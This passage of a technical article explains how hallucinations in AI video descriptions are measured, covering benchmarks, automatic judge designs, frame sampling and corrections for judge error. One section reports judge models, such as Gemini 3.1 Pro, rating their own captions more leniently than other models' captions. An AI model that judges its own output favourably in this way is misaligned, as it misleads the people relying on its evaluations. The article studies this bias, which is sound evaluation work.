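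The 99 percent precision isn't directly comparable with the roughly 64 percent that the Gemini models achieved with timed citations on WorldSense, because the tasks and judges differ. Part of the gap surely arises because naming the right video is easier than naming the right five seconds. The validation topics may also have been easier; on the official test, TRACE's citation precision was 49.8 percent. Yan and colleagues list citations with timestamps as future work.

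### EG-VQA and newer models

*EG-VQA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires evidence to be right in both time and content. For each question about a video, a model gives an answer and a list of evidence, each item with a start time, an end time and a short description of what happens. The test set has 2,889 questions about 336 videos. Questions in the full dataset have an average of 2.27 pieces of reference evidence.

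Their measure, EG-F1, pairs the model's evidence with the reference evidence. A pair counts only if its overlap ratio reaches a minimum and the two descriptions are similar enough in meaning. Each item can belong to only one pair. If M is the number of pairs:

precision = M ÷ pieces of evidence the model gave

recall = M ÷ pieces of evidence in the reference

EG-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. In the bus stop example, "a cyclist passes, 0:15–0:18" would fail because it shares no time with 0:20–0:24. Citing 0:00–1:00 would fail because the segment is far too long, and citing 0:18–0:26 would pass with an overlap ratio of 50 percent.

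Huang and colleagues average the results for three combinations of thresholds, with a minimum overlap of 30 or 50 percent:

| | Answer accuracy, with half credit for partly correct answers | Evidence at the right time (F1) | Evidence with the right time and content (EG-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.0% | 73.8 | 56.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.0% | 32.8 | 10.6 |
| GPT-4o | 45.2% | 15.6 | 3.3 |
| EG-Reasoner | 42.7% | 37.9 | 12.3 |
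| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.2% | 17.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 40.6% | 20.7 | 5.9 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Luna answered almost equally well, but the newer model's EG-F1 was three times as high. This shows more clearly than the comparison of the two Gemini 3 models that similar accuracy can hide a difference in grounding, because here every answer had to include evidence and the newer model's evidence was better. EG-Reasoner, which Huang and colleagues trained from the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gave the best evidence of all the models. Its training rewarded it for giving the right segments, which suggests that models cite poorly partly because their developers haven't trained them to cite well.

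GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.7 Plus are the newest models in these tests. Huang and colleagues gave each model 64 evenly spaced frames at limited resolution, so the results don't show how well the models would do if they could search the video.

EG-F1 depends heavily on how similar the wording has to be, so GPT-5.6 Luna's score of 10.6 doesn't mean that only a tenth of its evidence was good. With a minimum overlap of 30 percent, raising the required similarity from 0.5 to 0.75 lowered the people's score from 84.6 to 47.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 25.6 to 4.1. The people's score fell because they had described the same events in different words, not because they had looked at different moments.

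Wording similarity is also a poor test of counts and positions, since changing "three" to "four" or "left" to "right" barely alters a sentence. Someone who uses EG-F1 to check the segments a model cites still has to judge counts and positions from the frames.

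## Building an automatic judge that looks at the footage

A person can check the bus stop description in a few minutes, but a large test may contain tens of thousands of claims, so researchers usually use software. An automatic judge takes a claim and some footage and returns a verdict or a score. The main designs fail in different ways, and the wording of the request and the choice of frames can matter as much as the design.

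### Measuring similarity between words and frames

The simplest judges measure how closely a text matches the footage. *EMScore* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs, to turn every frame and every word into a list of numbers called an embedding. CLIP gives matching images and texts similar embeddings, so the similarity between two embeddings indicates how well a frame fits a word.

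EMScore makes two comparisons and averages them. One compares the whole caption with the average of all the frames. The other works word by word and is the F1 of two measures:

precision = average similarity between each word and its best-matching frame

recall = average similarity between each frame and its best-matching word

Common words such as "the" have less weight in the precision. Because the method compares the text with the video, it needs no reference description and can give credit for details that a reference leaves out. In one example, a correct caption mentions a man jumping off a rock, which none of the human captions mention. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated the caption 0.917 and EMScore gave it 0.836, while ROUGE-L, which compares a caption's wording with the references, gave it 0.432.

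Sarto, Barraco and colleagues kept this method but retrained the last layers of CLIP, and called the resulting score PAC-S (*Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Image and Video Captioning Evaluation*, 2023). They used more than 120,000 captioned photographs, and added a machine-written caption for each photograph and a generated image for each human caption.

Both scores can be high for a false claim if each of its words fits the footage. "The woman is to the left of the dog" and "the woman is to the right of the dog" differ by one word, and both can score high on any frame that contains a woman and a dog. Training does little to correct this because the models learn to tell a picture's own caption from the captions of other pictures, which seldom differ from it only in a direction or a number.

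EMScore's recall also lowers the score of a short claim for leaving out everything else in the frames, so precision alone is the better score for checking single claims. Averaging the frames gives brief events little weight. A cyclist in view for four seconds of a minute-long clip contributes only about 7 percent of the average.

Neither score has a natural dividing line between true and false, so Chen and colleagues, who compared several designs, had to set cut-offs using 100 practice examples. They chose 0.265 for EMScore and 0.756 for PAC-S.

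### Training a model to decide

Another approach is to train a video-language model for the task. Chen and colleagues describe Owl-Con, a version of mPLUG-Owl-Video trained to decide whether a video supports a text. It takes 32 frames and the text and returns a score, and they counted scores of about 0.53 or higher as support. Its training data included contrast captions, which resemble a true caption but misdescribe the video.

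Unlike a similarity score, this design can learn to distinguish "left" from "right". But its performance depends on which kinds of error its training covered, and its results varied widely between error types. The score also doesn't show which detail is wrong, so if Owl-Con rejects "a woman in a red coat carries a box", the scorer can't tell whether the problem is the woman, the coat or the box.

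### Checking facts in order

Jing, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *FIFA*, locate errors by breaking the text into facts before checking it:

1. GPT-4o extracts the descriptive facts about what exists, its attributes (including number), its actions and relations, and the scene as a whole.
2. It adds "event-level" facts, which combine the details of everything involved in an event.
3. It turns each fact into a yes/no question and lists which questions depend on which.
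4. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a video-language model, answers the questions from the video.
5. A fact scores 1 if the answers to its own question and to those it depends on are all yes. Otherwise it scores 0. The final score is the average.

Checking event-level facts catches errors that splitting can hide. Suppose a video shows one person in red clothes and another in a blue hat, but the description puts both on the same person. "One person wears red clothes" and "one person wears a blue hat" are both true, so only a fact that combines them reveals the mistake.

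The dependencies work like FIHA's question trees and prevent contradictory verdicts. Suppose a description of the driveway invents a man in a green hat to the left of the van, and the model correctly answers no about the man but yes about the van, the hat and the man's position. Three yeses out of four would score 75 percent without the dependencies, but with them only the yes about the van counts, so the score is 25 percent. In a test on 120 samples, half of them generated videos, removing the dependencies lowered the correlation with people's ratings from 0.63 to 0.59.

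The dependencies can also magnify the judge's errors. If the man is real but the model misses him, the score also falls to 25 percent, even though the description is entirely true. About 80 percent of the model's answers agreed with people's. If it recognised true facts at that rate and its errors were independent, a true fact that depends on two others would pass only about half the time (0.8³).

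An average can also hide a false fact. Chen and colleagues accepted any answer that scored at least 0.8, so an answer with five facts could pass even if one was false. The individual verdicts are more useful than the average for measuring hallucinations.

### Asking a general model directly

Jing and colleagues justify using a model as the checker by arguing that short yes/no answers tend to contain few hallucinations. The most direct design is to give a general video-language model the claim and the clip and ask for a verdict, which relies on the same assumption.

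Chen and colleagues used a careful version of this request. Their prompt has the model judge one answer at a time, without assuming that an alternative exists, and return only ACCEPT or REJECT. The model must reject an answer if the video contradicts or does not support it, if it is incomplete or irrelevant to the question, or if the evidence is insufficient.

That suits a test with one true and one false answer to each question, but it makes a rejection hard to interpret. The judge could reject "A child stands by the van" because the driveway is empty or because the frames are too dark. Someone measuring hallucinations should drop the requirement to answer a question and give the judge three possible verdicts: supported, contradicted and cannot tell.

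When this design fails, it is typically because the judge agrees with the claim it should be checking. "Does the video show a child by the van?" is a leading question because it contains the claim, and a model can answer yes without using the picture.

### How three judges handled the same 40 claims

Kumar tested this on the 40 claims his pipeline, GroundedVQA, drafted about the ten-minute cartoon in answer to 12 questions. He checked the claims in three ways.

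The first version gave a small vision model, Qwen2-VL-2B, a frame and a claim, and asked whether the image supported the claim. The model flagged none of the 40 claims. It confirmed that "the car in the video is blue" when given a frame from a film that contains no car, and its stated reasons consistently repeated the claim.

In the second version, the vision model captioned the frame without receiving the claim, which Kumar calls blind captioning. A language model, Qwen2.5-3B, then compared the caption with the claim. With a strict prompt, it flagged all 40 claims, including one that mentioned a squirrel, because the caption had "squirrel character". With a prompt that asked it to tolerate paraphrases, it flagged none.

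The third version kept the blind captions but replaced the language model with a small classifier trained only to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Kumar removed timestamps from the claims first, since a caption of a frame wouldn't mention the time. A claim passed if the caption of the cited frame, or of a neighbouring one, entailed it:

| Type of question | Claims | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Flagged |
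|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 19 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With a false premise | 14 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| About the beginning or end | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | 28 | 8 | 4 | 12 |

This was clearly the best of the three. It passed every factual claim, and the only false-premise claims it passed were the three that were evasive but true. This kind of check cannot cover claims about the beginning and end, because the pipeline often retrieved a frame from the wrong part of the film and the classifier passed claims that were true of that frame. If a description contains "at the start", the scorer has to check the time separately.

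The paper's figures are inconsistent. In a table comparing the designs, the classifier's overall flag rate is 0.68, or about 27 of the 40 claims, but in the breakdown it flags 12, or 30 percent. The same table lists a rate of 0.12 for the language model, although the text reports only 0 and 100 percent. The breakdown is more credible for the classifier because the counts by question and by label both add up to 12.

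The result for factual claims is also weaker than it looks. A judge that wrongly flagged 10 percent of true claims would still have about a 14 percent chance of flagging none of 19. More importantly, the same vision model captioned the frames both for drafting the answers and for checking them. If it mistook a rabbit for a squirrel both times, the false claim would pass. The 19 passes show that the classifier can recognise a paraphrase, but not that the claims were true of the film.

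Kumar concludes that the type of judge matters more than its size or the prompt's wording. The experiment can't establish that, since it used only one animated film, a vision model with two billion parameters and a language model with three billion. Chen and colleagues asked larger models directly and got much better results. Qwen3-VL-8B rejected 83 percent of the false answers, although LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, an older model of similar size, rejected only 26 percent. A direct question can therefore work, but the scorer has to test each model before relying on it.

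### When the caption leaves something out

A blind caption can't copy an invented detail from the claim, because the captioning model never received the claim. For the same reason, it may omit the detail that needs checking. Suppose the claim is "a woman wears a red coat" and the caption of the frame is "Three people wait at a bus stop next to a dog". The caption neither supports nor rules out the coat, so the correct label is neutral, even if the coat is plainly visible in the frame. Counts and positions are especially likely to be missing, because a short caption rarely gives the position of everything in the picture.

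A neutral label doesn't mean that a claim is false. In Kumar's test, seven of the 11 flagged claims from false-premise questions were neutral, because a caption of a frame without a car doesn't usually mention that there is no car. A judge that flagged only contradictions would have missed all seven. But an invented car and a real coat that the caption omitted get the same label, so the label alone can't distinguish them.

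The solution is to treat a neutral result as a reason to look again. If the caption entails the claim, the judge can accept it. Otherwise, a vision model should go back to the frames and answer a question about the missing detail, such as "What is each person wearing?" This directs the model to the coats without suggesting a colour. If the frames don't show whether the claim is true, the claim is neutral with respect to the footage itself and counts as unsupported.

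Contradictions need a second look too. If a caption mentions two people and the claim mentions three, the caption may be wrong.

### Returning a probability

Sometimes the evidence supports a claim too strongly for "cannot tell" but not strongly enough for a firm "yes". *Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference* (2026) introduces CLUE, a judge that returns a probability between 0 and 1. CLUE takes a claim along with a video, a sound recording, a text or a combination of these. The organizers of the MAGMaR shared task used it as their judge.

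CLUE divides the range from 0 to 1 into 100 steps and has a special token for each. The model gives every token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The final probability is the weighted average:

probability = sum of (value of each step × its weight)

If the model put 70 percent of the weight on 0.9 and 30 percent on 0.5, the weighted average would be 0.78. Averaging this way allows finer distinctions than having the model write a number.

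A larger "teacher" model produced the training labels for video by judging each claim five times. The researchers then trained CLUE, a three-billion-parameter model, to give the most weight to answers near the combined result. CLUE can therefore inherit the teacher's mistakes. It does use the footage, since removing the video lowered its accuracy on yes/no judgments about the picture from 74.6 to 46.5 percent. The paper describes CLUE as better than every other model on such judgments, but in its own results Qwen3-VL-32B, about ten times as large, scored 81.1 percent.

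A claim can get a low probability without being false, because the task instructions give a low probability to any claim that the evidence doesn't support, even a plausible one. Contradicted and neutral claims can therefore get similar scores. A middling score is also ambiguous, since 0.5 could come from weights concentrated around the middle or split between "almost certainly true" and "almost certainly false".

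Adding up the claims' probabilities gives an estimate of how many are supported. If ten claims each have a well-calibrated probability of 0.8, about eight should be supported. Probabilities also help a scorer decide which claims a person should check first.

Another way to estimate confidence is to ask the same question several times. *VideoHEDGE* (Gautam, Midoglu and colleagues, 2026) does this with models that answer questions about football clips. It collects answers about the original clip and about copies with noise and altered brightness, contrast and colour, then groups the answers by meaning. Disagreement among the answers about the original clip was often little better than chance at identifying wrong ones. The measure that did best also included the effect of the altered copies.

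A scorer could apply the same method to a judge's verdicts. The method shows whether a verdict is stable, but not whether it is right, because a judge that makes the same mistake every time will appear confident.

### Choosing the frames

The gap between the judge's frames should be shorter than the briefest event in the claim. At the bus stop, the cyclist is in view for four seconds but may be directly behind the people for less than one. A frame every second would show that a cyclist passed but could miss the moment when the cyclist was behind them. The judge also needs frames at least as close together as those the describer received, or it may reject something the describer correctly reported.

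A fixed sampling rate, such as four frames per second for short segments, is easier to interpret than a fixed number of frames, which covers a long segment more thinly than a short one. Processing time is seldom a reason to check only one frame, because Kumar's software took about 0.6 seconds on a laptop to caption a frame and compare it with a claim.

If one supporting frame is enough to accept a claim, as in Kumar's software, checking more frames also makes the judge more likely to accept a false one. If each frame had an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly supporting a false claim, the chance of accepting that claim would be 14 percent with three frames and 64 percent with 20. Frames from the same clip aren't independent, so the real increase would probably be smaller, but any claim that only one frame supports is still worth rechecking.

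A single frame is enough to check only some claims. One clear frame can confirm "there is a dog", but "nobody is at the door" has to be true in every frame. For claims about actions, the judge should receive the frames together and in order, because a single frame can't show whether a woman is putting down a box or picking it up.

The judge should check the exact cited segment first. If the claim fails there, the judge can check a fixed margin around the segment, such as one second on either side, and then the rest of the video. The scorer should record which stage found the evidence, to separate misplaced claims from grounded ones. Some claims need earlier footage even in the first check. For example, a judge can't check "the same woman comes back" without also seeing her first appearance.

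Resolution matters most for small or distant things. Reducing a frame's height from 1,080 to 270 pixels shrinks a 40-pixel-tall dog to 10 pixels. The judge may then be unable to tell it from a cat, or may miss it. Enlarging part of the original frame can help, but the judge also needs the whole frame, because a crop may cut out the van the dog is supposed to be next to. If the original is too blurred, enlarging it adds no information and the verdict should be "cannot tell". Annotators for *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) used a similar "unknown" label for objects too small to recognise in still images.

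### Asking without suggesting the answer

The scorer can avoid many leading questions by asking for the detail itself:

| Claim | Leading question | More neutral question |
|---|---|---|
| Four people wait at a bus stop | "Are four people waiting?" | "How many people are waiting at the bus stop?" |
| A woman wears a red coat | "Is the woman's coat red?" | "What is each person wearing?" |
| The woman is to the left of the dog | "Is the woman to the left of the dog?" | "Where is the woman relative to the dog?" |
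| A child stands by the van | "Is there a child by the van?" | "Who or what is next to the van?" |

Some of the neutral questions, such as "Where is the woman relative to the dog?", still assume that the things they mention exist, so the judge should check that first, as FIFA does. A separate step can then compare the answers with the claim, and ordinary software can do this for numbers.

The judge should receive one claim per call. If it receives a whole list, an early verdict may influence later ones, and an invented man in claim 2 can make his green hat in claim 3 seem more believable. Separate calls don't remove every bias, though. Saito and colleagues submitted each caption sentence on its own, without indicating its position, yet judges still gave higher scores to sentences from the beginning of a caption, whether they were true or false. One likely reason is that captions tend to open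 with general statements, which sound plausible for many pictures.

Saito and colleagues also found that judges were particularly weak at detecting wrong numbers and wrong directions, such as which way an object faces. For counts and positions, the results of a detector or tracker are therefore worth giving to the judge as well.

### Judges from the same model family

A judge may share the describer's blind spots, or find its style of writing convincing. Saito and colleagues had several models judge captions written by GPT-4o and by the 109-billion-parameter version of Llama 4. The scores are the chance, in percent, that a judge rates a randomly chosen true sentence above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 50:

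| Judge | GPT-4o's captions | Llama 4 109B's captions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 109B | 67.8 | 59.9 |
| Llama 4 400B | 71.9 | 64.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.7 | 73.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.7 | 83.0 |

Llama 4's captions were slightly easier to judge for GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Pro but harder for both Llama models. The larger Llama model had not written them, so avoiding the exact model that wrote the description isn't enough to prevent this problem. The captions described still images, but there is no obvious reason why video would remove the problem.

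The judge should therefore come from a different model family than the describer. If several describers are being compared, no single judge may meet this condition for all of them, and using a different judge for each would make the scores hard to compare. Averaging the scores of two judges from different families is a reasonable compromise. On most sets of captions, the average of Llama 4 109B and GPT-5-mini did better than either alone. The exception was Llama 4's own captions, where the average did slightly worse than GPT-5-mini alone.

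## Testing the judge against people and planted errors

An automatic judge also makes mistakes, and these affect the error rate it reports. Missing an invented child makes the describing model look more accurate than it is, while rejecting a real dog makes it look less accurate.

Scorers can look for these mistakes in two ways. They can plant errors by changing a detail in a true statement and checking whether the judge flags the change. They can also have people check real descriptions against the footage, then compare the judge's verdicts with theirs. Planted errors take little work to create and are easy to sort by type, but only people's checks show how the judge handles the mistakes that models make.

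### Results on planted errors

Chen and colleagues tested 15 judges on 800 of VidHalLoc's 2,000 answer pairs, 100 for each of eight types of error. Each pair has a true answer and a slightly altered version that is false. The judges saw one answer at a time and got a pair right only if they accepted the true answer and rejected the false one. Random verdicts would get 25 percent of pairs right.

| Judge | True answers accepted | False answers rejected | Pairs right |
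|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.3% | 84.6% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 95.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5 | 83.6% | 92.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 98.1% | 48.0% | 46.8% |
| FIFA | 44.3% | 88.9% | 34.6% |
| Owl-Con | 67.5% | 59.3% | 33.1% |
| PAC-S | 47.8% | 56.9% | 7.3% |
| EMScore | 66.6% | 37.1% | 6.5% |

The first four are general models given a prompt, and the last four are dedicated detectors built to check text against pictures or video. The best dedicated detector, FIFA, caught most of the false answers but also rejected more than half of the true ones. Qwen3-Omni-Instruct accepted nearly every true answer, but also half of the false ones.

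PAC-S and EMScore did much worse than random verdicts because they usually put the true and false answers on the same side of the cut-off. Changing one detail hardly affects a similarity score. EMScore accepted both answers in 60 percent of the pairs and rejected both in 31 percent, but it still gave the true answer the higher score in 62 percent. A judge can therefore be better at comparing two statements than at deciding whether one is true, but someone scoring a description has only one statement to check.

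The dedicated detectors' results also varied by type of error. These are the shares of pairs they got right for three of the types:

| | EMScore | PAC-S | Owl-Con | FIFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 4% | 1% | 67% | 39% |
| Quantity | 6% | 13% | 48% | 56% |
| Static relation | 7% | 5% | 17% | 37% |

Each figure comes from 100 pairs, so most of the larger ones could be off by about ten points in either direction. Owl-Con's lead on existence and FIFA's lead on relations are too large to be chance, but the difference on quantity could be due to chance. A scorer who chose Owl-Con because it was good at finding invented people would get poor results on claims about where people were standing.

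For the general models, Chen and colleagues plot the results by type in a chart and give exact figures only for two groups of types. One group is the five types about people and objects, with 500 pairs, and the other is the remaining three types, with 300. Gemini 3 Flash did 26.6 points better on the five types. If x is its accuracy on them:

83.63 = (500x + 300(x − 26.6)) ÷ 800

This gives x = 93.6 percent. The same calculation gives 89.4 percent for Qwen3.6-27B and 87.4 percent for GPT-5. These models are considerably better at checking who, what, how many and where than you would expect from their overall scores.

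### Why real errors may be harder or easier to catch

The AI agents that built VidHalLoc dropped any fact that the footage didn't clearly settle, even after a second look. The benchmark therefore leaves out ambiguous claims that a real description may contain, such as one about a dark shape behind a van. The agents also had to recognise a fact correctly before they could write a false version of it, so the benchmark is biased towards details that at least one model can make out.

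Real errors often arise because something in the footage misled the describing model, and the same thing may mislead the judge. *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a ten-second domestic clip. Gemini 3.1 Pro mistook one person's two hands for two people. It wrote that one of them held a fabric and the other a green bottle, and that they then squeezed and twisted the fabric together. In the reviewer's correction, one person sprinkles liquid from the bottle onto the cloth and wipes a tiled wall with it. A judge that also sees two people would accept most of the original caption. The agents that wrote VidHalLoc's false answers had no access to the video at that stage, so the footage may contain nothing that would mislead a judge into accepting their false details.

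But planted errors can also be harder to catch than real ones, because a planted error changes only one detail, while a model may describe a whole scene that never took place. So it is hard to predict whether a judge will do better or worse on real descriptions.

The mix of errors differs too. VidHalLoc has equal numbers of each type, and half of its answers are false. A home camera's descriptions might contain many claims about colour, few about position, and far more true claims than false ones, so a judge's average accuracy on VidHalLoc isn't a good estimate of its accuracy on that product.

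### How often judges agree with people about single claims

Martin and colleagues tested possible judges for MiRAGE on claims from WikiVideo, the collection of news videos in which people had marked what each video supports. Half of the test claims had support and half did not:

| Judge | Correct verdicts on video |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 50.5% |
| CLUE (3B) | 74.6% |
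| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 79.6% |

A judge that always gave the same verdict would score 50 percent. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored so far below this that the form of its answers may have been a problem, as well as what it could make out. The Qwen models also received only one small frame (256 by 256 pixels) for every two seconds of video, and sharper, more frequent frames might have improved the results. However, on-screen text supported many of the claims, so 79.6 percent may be too high for claims about people's positions.

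Wan and colleagues compared judges with people on 917 examples from MuRGAT, which tests whether the segments a model cites support its claims. The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, had an F1 of 73.1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 72.9 with a simpler prompt, and the researchers used it for their benchmark because it was more efficient. The two human annotators agreed on 86.1 percent of such verdicts.

Gemini 3 Flash scored 65.8 on this test with its best prompt, the lowest of the three Gemini models, although it scored the highest of any judge on VidHalLoc. The tests differ in several ways. For example, many of MuRGAT's claims concern sound or educational graphs. But the contrast is still a good reason not to choose a judge based only on its results on planted errors.

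### When the total agrees but the verdicts don't

MuRGAT's full score agrees with people much better than its individual verdicts do. Wan and colleagues calculated the correlation between automatic and human scores for each part of the measure, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none:

| Part of the score | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Coverage (whether checkable sentences have citations) | 0.97 |
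| Precision of the citations | 0.65 |
| Recall of the citations | 0.59 |
| Full score | 0.86 |

The full score multiplies coverage by citation quality. Software can measure coverage almost perfectly because it doesn't have to look at the video. Coverage also varied widely between the models, so it had a large effect on the full score. A model that cites nothing gets zero from both people and software, which raises the correlation between their scores without testing whether the judge can check a claim.

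Opposite errors can also cancel out in the total. Suppose a description makes 20 claims and five are false. The judge catches three of the false claims, misses two and wrongly rejects two true ones. It reports five false claims, which is the right total, but four of its 20 verdicts are wrong. Someone who used those verdicts to correct the description would delete two true statements and keep two false ones.

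A judge's scores can correlate highly with the true hallucination rates and still be too high or too low. If a judge overstated every model's rate by ten percentage points, its scores would correlate perfectly with the true rates and rank the models correctly.

### Why a quality rating is the wrong comparison

People's judgments are a useful check only if they checked each claim against the footage. Martin and colleagues had three people rate articles written from videos on a scale of 1 to 5, considering accuracy, completeness, coherence, relevance and fluency. They also had people check every claim against the videos. The agreement between the ratings and the claim checks was 11.9, where 100 would mean identical rankings. When people checked the claims against a reference article instead, the agreement was 65.7.

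One possible reason is that the articles came from three versions of one system, and one version wrote without seeing the videos. An article about a well-known event can be accurate and readable even if the videos don't support much of it. The test covered only ten topics, so the figure of 11.9 is imprecise. Still, asking people "How good is this description?" would be a risky way to validate a hallucination judge, because they may reward good writing or correct background knowledge.

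### What reviewers found when they corrected captions

Khedia and colleagues collected more detailed judgments. Six models described 196 clips, most of them under 30 seconds. Each model wrote an overview of each clip and a separate timeline divided into windows of a few seconds. Reviewers judged 1,144 overviews, accepting 752 as written and correcting the other 392. They also accepted or rejected each timeline window.

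The researchers then tested whether automatic scores could separate the accepted overviews from the rejected ones. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen accepted overview gets a better score than a randomly chosen rejected one. A useless score would have an AUC of 0.5:

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| BLEU-4, which compares word sequences with approved descriptions | 0.510 |
| A similar measure based on CIDEr | 0.528 |
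| Length, with shorter counted as better | 0.524 |
| Number of defects found by Gemini 3.1 Pro from the video | 0.558 |

Only the last result is distinguishable from chance, with a 95 percent interval of 0.519 to 0.597. The word-overlap scores did no better than counting words.

The result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because the model counted defects in both the overview and the timeline, while the reviewers judged only the overview. Even a perfect judge would have seemed to disagree with them whenever only the timeline had defects. The model also had to search the whole text for defects, which is a different task from checking one claim at a time.

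The judge models also appeared to score their own captions more leniently. Gemini 3.1 Pro found an average of 1.19 defects in its own captions and between 1.64 and 2.48 in those of the other models it judged, although reviewers had rejected 41.5 percent of Gemini's overviews, the second-highest rate. Kimi K3, tested on a smaller sample, also found fewer defects in its own captions than in the others. Bias doesn't explain the whole difference for Gemini, because it wrote the shortest captions and so had fewer chances to make mistakes.

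#### Errors that a reading of the whole misses

The reviewers recorded more errors of every kind when they went through the timelines window by window:

| Error | Captions with this error in the overview | Captions with this error in the windows |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 23.3% | 33.9% |
| Important omission | 11.5% | 17.9% |
| Camera or shot misunderstood | 2.7% | 12.8% |
| Unsupported inference | 2.4% | 4.9% |
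| Wrong time or order | 0.3% | 1.0% |

Khedia and colleagues conclude that reading a description as a whole hides errors, particularly those about the camera. However, the reviewers were reading different texts, and the timelines had a median length of 224 words, compared with 64 to 95 for the overviews, depending on the model. The extra text alone could explain the increase in factual errors. It is less likely to explain the nearly fivefold increase in camera errors, but the timeline had a field for camera work, so models had to make claims there that they could leave out of the overview.

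Errors about the camera can also cause errors about objects. In one clip, Gemini 3.1 Pro misread the camera's forward movement and wrote that small objects were rolling towards the foreground, when they were rolling towards the background.

"Factual error" includes wrong people, objects, actions, attributes, counts and positions, so the table doesn't show how often the models miscounted. "Unsupported inference" includes claims about identity, emotion and relationships. Reviewers recorded error types only for text they rejected, so all the percentages are minimums.

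The study also did not measure how well two people working separately would agree. One reviewer corrected each caption, and a second person checked the result after seeing the first person's work. The second person changed only 20 of 1,143 overview verdicts, which gives a kappa of 0.961. That figure reflects how often the second person overruled the first, and two people working separately could have disagreed much more.

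Khedia and colleagues work for Deccan AI, which distributes the captions and corrections through its own data site. The company may therefore have an interest in showing that human correction finds things that automatic scores miss. An independent replication with two separate reviewers would make the results more convincing.

### Judges on very long videos

A judge has to find the evidence before it can check a claim, and this gets harder as the recording gets longer. Islam and Song (2026) tested this in *PLAYLISTEVAL* with seven video collections, each about 100 hours long. Each question requires evidence from two separate parts of a collection. For each question, an AI model wrote a correct answer and four worse ones with planted visual errors, such as a wrong colour or position. The judge received two answers of different quality and had to pick the better one, so guessing would score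 50 percent.

The judges received 128 frames, either evenly spaced or chosen for their relevance to the question. These were the four best:

| Judge | Relevant frames | Evenly spaced frames |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.4% | 71.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 73.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5% | 69.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 71.4% | 65.7% |

On a sample of 152 pairs, people agreed with the intended answer 93.0 percent of the time. Three models that other researchers trained specifically as judges scored between 47.8 and 52.7 percent, no better than guessing.

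The scores of 71 to 75 percent don't measure how often these models would misjudge ordinary claims. Islam and Song made the test harder by keeping only pairs that at least one of two weaker models had got wrong. But choosing between two answers can be easier than judging one on its own, as the VidHalLoc results for EMScore suggest.

The researchers examined 100 pairs that the four strongest judges had misjudged. In about 61 percent, the search hadn't found the right part of the collection. In another 15 percent, it had found the right 30 seconds, but the sampled frames didn't include the deciding moment. The judge misread a clear frame in only about 6 percent. Most of the remaining errors were faulty reasoning about evidence the judge had received.

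This is encouraging for descriptions that cite a short segment, because the judge can check that segment first. The problem returns when a claim fails there and the judge has to search the rest of the recording. If a description puts a real visitor at the wrong time and the judge can't find the visit elsewhere in the day, the judge will label the claim fabricated when it is only misplaced. In long recordings, people should check at least a sample of the claims that the judge labels fabricated.

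Some weaker judges, including Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, reversed their decision on about half the pairs when the two answers swapped places. Anyone who asks a judge to compare two descriptions should run the comparison in both orders.

### Correcting the error rate for the judge's mistakes

If scorers know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct the total it reports. Suppose a judge catches 80 percent of false claims and wrongly flags 10 percent of true ones. It checks 100 claims, of which 20 are false:

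- It flags 16 of the 20 false claims.
- It also flags 8 of the 80 true claims.

The judge reports 24 false claims, but only 16 of them are false, and it has missed four others. In general:

reported rate = catch rate × true rate + wrong-flag rate × (1 − true rate)

Here the true rate is the real share of false claims. Rearranging gives:

true rate = (reported rate − wrong-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − wrong-flag rate)

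In the example, this is (24 − 10) ÷ (80 − 10), or 20 percent. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

The correction matters most when errors are rare. The same judge would give these results on other sets of 100 claims:

| False claims | Claims flagged | Flagged claims that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0% |
| 10 | 17 | 47% |
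| 20 | 24 | 67% |
| 50 | 45 | 89% |

A describing model with no false claims would appear to have an error rate of 10 percent. A model with 20 false claims makes twice as many errors as one with 10, but the judge's totals of 24 and 17 make the difference look much smaller.

The VidHalLoc results show how much the choice of judge could matter. The next table uses each judge's error rates on the five types about people and objects, worked out in the same way as Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on them. The last column is the number of false claims that the judge would report if 20 out of 100 were false:

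| Judge | False answers caught | True answers wrongly flagged | Reported, if 20 are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.0% | 1.8% | 20 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 93.6% | 4.6% | 22 |
| GPT-5 | 96.6% | 11.0% | 28 |
| Owl-Con | 71.8% | 37.0% | 44 |
| FIFA | 87.4% | 46.4% | 55 |

GPT-5 caught the most false answers, but its total would be less accurate than Qwen3.6-27B's because it also rejected more true ones. These figures only illustrate the effect, since the judges' error rates on real descriptions probably differ.

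The corrected figure is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it. If the judge in the first example wrongly flagged 5 percent of true claims instead of 10, a reported rate of 24 percent would mean a true rate of about 25 percent. If it wrongly flagged 15 percent, the true rate would be about 14 percent. The formula can also give a negative rate, which suggests that the error rates don't apply to the descriptions being scored.

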